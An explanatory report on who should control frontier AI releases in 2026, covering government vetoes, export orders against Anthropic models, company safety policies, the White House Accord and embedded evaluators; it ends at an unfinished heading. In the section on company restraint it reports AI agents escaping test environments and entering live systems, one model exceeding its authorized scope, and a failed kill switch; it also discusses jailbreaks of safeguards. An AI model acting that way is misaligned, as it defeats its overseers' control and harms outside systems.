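# Government Veto or Company Control over Frontier AI Models, and the Risks of Nationalization and Corporate Takeover

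## What is a government veto over a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples from 2026. A few companies, usually called developers, train frontier models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government veto is a public authority's power to forbid, delay, restrict or withdraw such a model against its developer's wishes.

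Until 2026, American developers mostly decided what to release and to whom. That June, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model offline. Congress had passed no law setting out such a power. *United States* (Tam), a survey of the emerging rules, describes bills that would require evaluation before deployment or let officials shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, but it is unclear what the party will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

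A right to inspect a model is weaker than a veto. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other partners get it. A model is "covered" if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorizes mandatory licensing, which would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Officials can therefore inspect a model but have no formal power under the scheme to block it. Critics doubt that the scheme works this way in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework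 voluntary "in name only".

### Where someone can say no

The earliest point at which a government could veto a model is training. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat AI rules, consider a licensing scheme that would require approval to train a model, release its weights or open API access to it. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. An API is an online interface that lets customers send requests to a model on machines the developer controls. A developer can switch off an API, but nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

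Developers use new models internally before releasing them, for instance to write code. A veto that covers only release doesn't restrict this use. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that an unreleased model can still leak to an adversary, or an insider can misuse it (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). She favors assessing the most capable models inside each company roughly every quarter, regardless of release schedules.

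Selected partners get access next. Anthropic gave a small group access to its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In July 2026, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate who could join such groups, citing two unnamed people (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official denied that the government gives approvals for releases. Public release comes after partner access, and is the step most people have in mind when they talk about a veto.

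Export controls are a separate kind of veto, and they can affect more than foreign users. A US export-control order bars foreign persons from a technology unless the Commerce Department grants a licence. The order against Fable 5 was of this kind, but Anthropic ended up withdrawing the model from everyone. A government can also veto a single use of a model and leave its other uses alone. Developers claim that power too. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* recounts how Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal strikes, and suffered severe penalties for it.

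The last form of veto is the power to recall a model after its release. The California governor's administration proposed such a power on November 16, 2026, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, but the state cannot use it unless the legislature agrees.

### Owning a company and controlling its models

Owning a company means holding title to it and taking its profits and losses, while controlling it means making its decisions. A government can own shares in a developer and have no say over its products, or decide every release without owning any shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides control into custody of the model, authority to release it, rules on who gets access, and the final decision when people disagree. On that view, seizing a company is the most extreme of a wide range of measures, and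 the fight over Fable 5 was about authority to release the model.

That seems right about release, but ownership still affects incentives. A company has too little reason to delay releasing a model if it won't pay for most of the damage the model does, and an official who loses nothing when a useful product is held back has too little reason to approve it quickly. So it helps to ask who bears the losses under any arrangement, as well as who decides.

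| Arrangement | Who decides release | Who bears the losses | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company control | The developer | Investors, if the product fails; outsiders, for harm that the courts do not make the company pay for | Nobody, before release; injured people can sue afterwards |
| Private ownership with a legal veto | The developer, unless an authority objects on grounds written in law | Investors, for delay; outsiders, for harm that the authority fails to prevent | The developer, in court |
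| Soft nationalization (the company stays private, the state decides important matters) | Officials, through orders, contracts or pressure | Mostly investors and outsiders, though neither group decides | The developer, if there is a formal order; hard to say otherwise |
| Hard nationalization (the state owns or runs the company) | The government | Taxpayers, and former owners if compensation falls short; outsiders, for uncompensated harm | Former owners, over the takeover; few people, over a release |

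The line between a legal veto and soft nationalization is blurry. A legal veto is one power with stated limits. Private ownership means less as officials also choose the company's customers and security rules, or act without stated limits. The Cairo Review describes the United States in mid-2026 as already on the path of soft nationalization, and treats hard nationalization as a measure for a crisis.

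### The same model under each arrangement

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The model refuses to help with attacks, but a tester has found a prompt that gets around the refusal (a jailbreak), and a proper fix will take three months. Releasing the model now rather than after the fix is worth $200 million to the company. Its engineers put the chance of a serious attack during those three months at 2 percent and the damage at $20 billion. The courts would make the company pay perhaps $1 billion of that.

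Under company control, the managers compare $200 million with an expected liability of $20 million (2 percent of $1 billion). They may still wait, out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but nobody can make them. If they release the model and the attack happens, hospitals and banks bear $19 billion of damage.

If a statute let an agency delay a release when an independent evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe, the evaluator would reproduce the jailbreak and the agency would order a delay. The company would lose its $200 million and go to court, where it could argue that the jailbreak works only on trivial flaws. If the judge agreed, the company could release the model.

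Under soft nationalization, the government may restrict a model without issuing an order. For example, an official might phone the company and ask it to limit the model to a list of approved customers, and the company might agree because it doesn't want to risk its defence contracts. It would still lose much of the revenue from a wider release, and without an order there would be little to challenge in court. A small hospital left off the list might never learn why, while the government's own hackers may well be using the model.

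Under hard nationalization, the people who want the model for intelligence work and the people who judge whether it is safe report to the same government. Taxpayers pay the $200 million cost of delay. No separate company remains to object, and any lawsuit by the former owners concerns the price of their shares.

### Timing, silence, proof and reasons

Laws that create a "veto" can work quite differently, most obviously in when the veto applies. A veto before release can prevent irreversible harm, so it is the only useful kind for open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes. But Toner points out that companies want to launch fast, which puts pressure on any pre-release check to be quick, and it may end up rushed. A veto after release can draw on evidence from real use, but by then people rely on the model. According to a July 2026 article in Lawfare, hundreds of millions of users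 have come to depend on a deployed model, and losing it suddenly would show other governments that relying on Washington is risky.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the authority does nothing, because that default decides every case the agency does not reach. Under a licensing rule, a model is blocked until the agency approves it, so an understaffed agency blocks models by falling behind. If officials instead have a deadline to object, any model the agency does not review in time is allowed. Anthropic's proposed Advanced AI Framework (2026) is closer to the objection rule. A developer that has done the required testing needs no permit, and the agency must find a specific violation before it can act. In one version, the agency must also bring a lawsuit, with provisional measures for imminent catastrophes.

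The burden of proof matters for a similar reason. In the invented example nobody can prove that the risk is 2 percent, so the model would be held back if the company had to show that it is safe, but released if the state had to show that it is dangerous. Mark and Scher put the burden on the company, which would have to demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it got permission, much as makers of aircraft and drugs do. California's proposal for emergency shutdowns puts it on the state, which would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans lose control. Anthropic would have outsiders do much of the work of assessing the danger. The agency it proposes could not act on its own estimate, but it could act if an independent evaluator, or the developer's own risk assessment, found a significant risk of catastrophe.

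The last question is whether the authority must explain itself. Developers can use published criteria to decide what to build towards, and written reasons give a court something to check. The American arrangements of 2026 are weak on both. The test for a covered model is classified, and under section 5(c), the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The administration reportedly finalized its framework in early August. Because nobody had published it, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking on October 13 which models it covers. It is hard to see why the rules should be secret, though there is a real argument for withholding the technical details of a case, since a public description of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions.

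### Why have a veto, and why not

The basic case for a veto starts from the gap between the company's expected liability, which is $20 million in the example, and the total expected damage, which is $400 million (2 percent of $20 billion). Stricter liability would narrow the gap, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and compensation does not reverse a catastrophe.

Competition also weakens a developer's incentive to wait. If it holds back a model while a rival releases a similar one, it loses customers, and the public gets little protection because attackers can use the rival's model. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." Under a veto that binds every developer, a company that waits no longer loses customers to rivals, at least not to those the veto can reach. The Strategist also argues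 that a government veto is more legitimate, because companies exist to compete and to reward investors, while a democratic state answers to all of its people.

Some developers accept much of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to airplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking rules that lock in its own dominance. They may be right about the motive, but the argument about outsiders and rivals doesn't depend on it.

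The first argument against a veto is that the government may block a model that should be released, which the same invented figures can illustrate. The $400 million leaves out the benefits to everyone who would have used the model well. If hospitals and banks would have gained $250 million by using it to repair their own software, release brings $450 million of benefit and the veto is a mistake. (This counts the company's $200 million in full, though some of that may only be taken from rivals.) If the chance of an attack is also really 1 percent, the expected damage is $200 million and the veto is an even bigger mistake. Officials must guess at these numbers, usually knowing less than the developer does. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make such trade-offs well. They also have a reason to be slow, because people blame an agency for the attack it allowed but rarely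 for the repairs that never happened.

Another worry is that officials will use the veto for purposes other than safety. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, reasonable ones at first and later perhaps limits on speech. Officials could also use the veto to favour particular companies. An article in Just Security suggests paying more attention to how the June order empowers the White House and industry together than to how it restricts industry.

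Any veto carries a risk of error and delay, however well Congress drafts it, but the risk of favouritism and revenge is greatest when the veto is unwritten. Anthropic's framework tries to address those risks by requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and by giving developers a fast route to a judge. Declining to pass a law doesn't remove the danger. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critic of the June order complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what the approval regime requires. The United States got that regime without any statute creating a veto, so for American developers in 2026 the practical alternative to a written veto may be an unwritten one.

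## How far do AI companies restrain themselves without a veto?

The large American developers all have procedures for holding back their own models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did so at some cost. If such procedures were good enough, a government veto would add delay and a risk of political abuse without making anyone much safer. So the case for a veto depends partly on how well the companies restrain themselves.

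### How a company's safety policy works

Under a typical policy, the company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests each new model for them, and promises certain safeguards if the model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

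Tests don't always show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, its highest level of cybersecurity risk, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In September it confirmed the rating but still began releasing the model, with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

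Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to check first that the risks had changed and to announce that it was relaxing them.

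In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind from its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for the change. A report on pausing that Fudan University summarizes found that one laboratory stopping alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so a pause has to be collective and verifiable by other parties. But the old pledge was most valuable in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue development in that situation.

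The episode also shows how easily a company can rewrite its own rules. A company can even keep two sets of rules at once. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, separate from the policy it actually follows.

### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic limited Mythos to the partners in Project Glasswing because of what the model could do in cybersecurity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei's later statement that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic chose the initial limit, but not all of the restraint was voluntary, since the White House later refused to let it widen the group.

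Most of the other pauses followed accidents. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of September, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had escaped their test environments and in some cases reached live systems outside. OpenAI's agents entered government websites in Australia and the United States, among other systems.

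OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until August 28. After another incident on September 20, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

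These were real sacrifices by companies in a fierce race, and no statute required them. However, safety policies were already in force when the agents got out, and the failures happened during training and testing, before there was any release to approve or refuse. A company may also be unable to stop a model immediately. Fladgate reports that in the September 20 incident, an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers shut it down manually.

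Anthropic's next pause looks less like a reaction to an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing development enough to steer it safely, though he still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay saying that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (making the model behave as people intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

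According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's account of the pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in its stock-market filing of October 26. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing is decent evidence that the pause happened, but it gives little indication of whether six weeks was enough.

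### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. (Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the meeting but did not sign.

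Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
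4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

Each layer checks the ones before it, but the last layer is still part of the company. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. It also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the paraphrase of its text in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord's measures could later become law.

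On December 3, officials met the companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others. A company that misses a date breaks no law, but the dates make it easier for outsiders to notice, since by February anyone will be able to ask a company such as Meta or xAI to name its auditor.

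### A standards body without a regulator behind it

The accord lets each company choose its own tests, so two companies could comply while doing very different things. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint body that could reduce these differences. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

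Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to reports summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

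The founders modeled the new authority on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Most brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. By contrast, an AI developer could decline to join the new authority, or leave after an unwelcome ruling. As of late September, the founders had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

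The founders also disagree among themselves. Inc. Russia, relaying The Information in October, reported that they had not settled key questions, without listing them. In September, they had still not decided whether the authority should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A body that only writes standards must rely on someone else's account of whether a model meets them. The companies' public positions also differ on enforcement. Amodei favours a government veto. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, answered Amodei's November essay within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass humans, which would rise as safety methods improve. They did not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

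Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia object that rules of this sort mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Meta would rather have each company take responsibility for its own products. Both men have interests at stake (Nvidia sells chips to developers, so it gains from having more of them), but the worry is reasonable. Testing and audits cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, and the founders would write standards that fit how they already work. When Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, similarly warned that it could look like "moat digging", Fladgate reports.

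The objection matters more if the authority becomes strong. If membership is optional and nobody demands its certificate, the authority can do little to keep newcomers out or restrain its members. It could do both if large customers or the government started to require the certificate. A public regulator could also favour incumbents, but the founders would not be writing its rules alone.

### Evaluators inside the company

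An outside auditor can only judge what the company lets it see. Amodei addressed this problem in his first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, of September 12. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that industry and democratic governments agree on a pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. Anthropic already published risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

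In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, for fear of losing trade secrets, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

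Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for one evaluator, the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can dispute the redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

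This is more than METR had before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it had received for an earlier review of Anthropic: a version of the company's report with five passages that were left out of the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator working inside the company can come across a problem that nobody mentioned, while one who relies on documents and written answers has to know what to ask.

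METR is also fairly independent. It takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its findings also matter to the public. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

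Even so, the companies choose their evaluators and decide how much access to give them. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks for Anthropic, has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish. OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedded evaluators by October 19. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

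### When a company's interest and the public's diverge

Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. For some kinds of failure he is right. A model that breaks into a customer's network embarrasses its maker at once, and the customer knows whom to sue. Restraint doesn't always cost a company its investors' goodwill either: Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. (A large index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so it is unclear how much of the rise had to do with the delay.)

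Companies have much less incentive to restrain themselves when outsiders bear most of the damage, as in the earlier jailbreak example. But competition can lead managers to release a dangerous model even if they care as much about the public's losses as about their own. Suppose the managers in that example care this much. Waiting three months costs the company $200 million and prevents $400 million of expected damage, so they wait. Now suppose there is a probability *p* that a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, and that attackers would use the rival's model just as readily. Waiting then prevents only (1 − *p*) × $400 million of expected damage, which exceeds the cost only if *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.75, waiting prevents $100 million of expected damage at a cost of $200 million, so the managers release the model. If all the rivals reason this way, they may all release,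 although everyone would be safer if they all waited.

Amodei answers that a responsible company can bring *p* down by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This works partly through recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI copied the promise on evaluators within days. But admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and Altman told employees in October that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals, according to Inc. Russia. Thezvi adds that a company that stays at the front to set an example also pushes the others to go faster.

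Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every developer wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, with exceptions for safety work. Amodei says it may lengthen, and he has good reason not to go much further alone. But the difference suggests that even a developer that thinks a long wait is wise for everyone will accept only a fraction of it while its rivals are free to continue. He has also written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

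Auditors cannot close this gap, because they have no power over the decision. If METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a model, it could tell the board and publish its reasons. Journalists, customers and employees might then put pressure on the company, which can work, particularly before a big sale of shares. But Anthropic could still release the model, and it could end the arrangement when the contract allows. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to stop, while under the accord the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. A statute could give an auditor's findings legal consequences. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that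 California officials proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories in November 2026.

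## How has the US government blocked or delayed model releases?

Between April and July 2026, the Trump administration opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to its Mythos model, issued an order that took two newer Anthropic models offline for 18 days, and got OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Only the action against the two newer models is known to have been a legal order. The administration then wrote rules for reviewing models before release but had not published them by mid-October.

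### The objection to wider Mythos access

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). By the end of April, about 50 organizations had access through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies. Mythos can find software flaws that, according to Anthropic, had gone unnoticed for decades.

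Officials were reportedly worried about security. The worry had some basis, because more users mean more chances for a leak, and that same week Anthropic was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission. But keeping companies out also creates a security risk, because a company without Mythos takes longer to find its own flaws.

Officials also reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* names David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). This concern was about the government's interests as a customer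 rather than about safety. A private customer that wanted priority would have to negotiate for it and probably pay, but the government could object to Anthropic serving other customers.

The administration apparently did this without a formal order. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official who told Bloomberg that the White House had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan. Anthropic had good reason to listen, because it was in court over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, and Amodei had just met White House officials to repair relations.

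### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On June 2, Trump signed the executive order on advanced AI. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, requires several agencies to develop the classified tests on which the threshold for a covered frontier model is based. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn how close its model came to the threshold.

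The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model after the government's 30 days. Rules protect the developer's trade secrets while officials have access.

The 30 days cover only the period before a model's release to partners. The order doesn't limit how long the model may then stay with them before its public release, so the whole process could take much longer than a month. The order also doesn't settle who decides when the company and the officials want different partners, as they did over Mythos.

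An earlier draft, from May, reportedly gave the government 90 days instead of 30. A 90-day wait could use up most of a company's lead, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the 30-day review may be too short to identify the risks. It also warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is narrow. The order already has one gap, because its test concerns cyber capabilities and would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

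Section 3(c), which denies any authority for mandatory licensing, limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the order does not rule out blocking a release under those powers. *The Captured Exception*, a commentary on the events of June, calls it strange that the government disclaimed licensing and ten days later sent a letter that took a model off the market. The sequence is strange as policy, but the letter didn't breach the order.

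The government also wanted to use these models itself. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum that told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA, which sets the threshold for review, already had access to Mythos. The NSA therefore knows a lot about what such a model can do, but it may also prefer that fewer outsiders have it.

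### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse, including hacking. It offered a smaller group Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards.

In a June 12 letter, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials seem to have first asked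 Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. It led to one because of how US law defines an export. Under export-control law, letting a foreign person inside the United States have controlled technology also counts as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. For example, a jet engine manufacturer may need a licence before it shows certain drawings to a visiting engineer from abroad. This is inconvenient but feasible, because the manufacturer knows who its engineers are and can keep a few of them out of a room.

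Anthropic had no such list. A user's location doesn't reveal nationality, since a French citizen may live in Ohio. Business customers make the problem harder. Thousands of employees at a bank may use Fable 5 through the bank's own software and a single account, and some of the requests come from automated agents. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for forgotten connections of this kind, including systems that switch automatically to the newest model.

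Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone on the day it received the letter. It may have been able to keep serving a few customers, such as federal agencies that already know their employees' citizenship. But the company had no time to work out which customers it could legally serve, and a wilful breach of export controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### The disputed jailbreak

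In a brief public explanation of the order, the government said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, but it did not publish the evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally.

Anthropic gave a much more specific account, in which the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks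 a wide range of hacking abilities.

If this is accurate, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic argued that a government that recalled models over flaws this small would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak.

However, a technique can expose more flaws than one demonstration reveals, and without its safeguards, Fable was the same model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably discover a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who had seen a first weakness in the safeguards might sensibly have wanted the model offline until experts had studied it. Officials may also have had classified evidence, for instance that a foreign intelligence service was already using the technique.

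But the order was badly suited to that danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a foreign spy would not state his nationality when opening an account. If the technique was as dangerous as the government feared, the total shutdown, which the letter did not ask for, protected the public better than the ban on foreigners would have. Anthropic said the technique was trivial, in which case hundreds of millions of people lost the model for no good reason. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view, though Anthropic supplied nearly all of it.

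### How the order ended

In the last week of June, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, about as many organizations as the White House had objected to in April. On June 30, the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

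On the same day, Anthropic committed to giving federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to assigning research teams to make sure the models did not conflict with government priorities. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. It isn't clear which of these commitments, if any, were conditions for lifting the order. The common scale does address the dispute, since Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how much a narrow jailbreak matters.

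Bove describes the result as a return to the earlier status quo. If so, it is hard to tell from the public record why Fable 5 was too dangerous on June 12 but safe enough on June 30. Anthropic's relationship with the government had changed in between. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried about buying into a company whose main product officials might switch off again.

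### OpenAI's staged release

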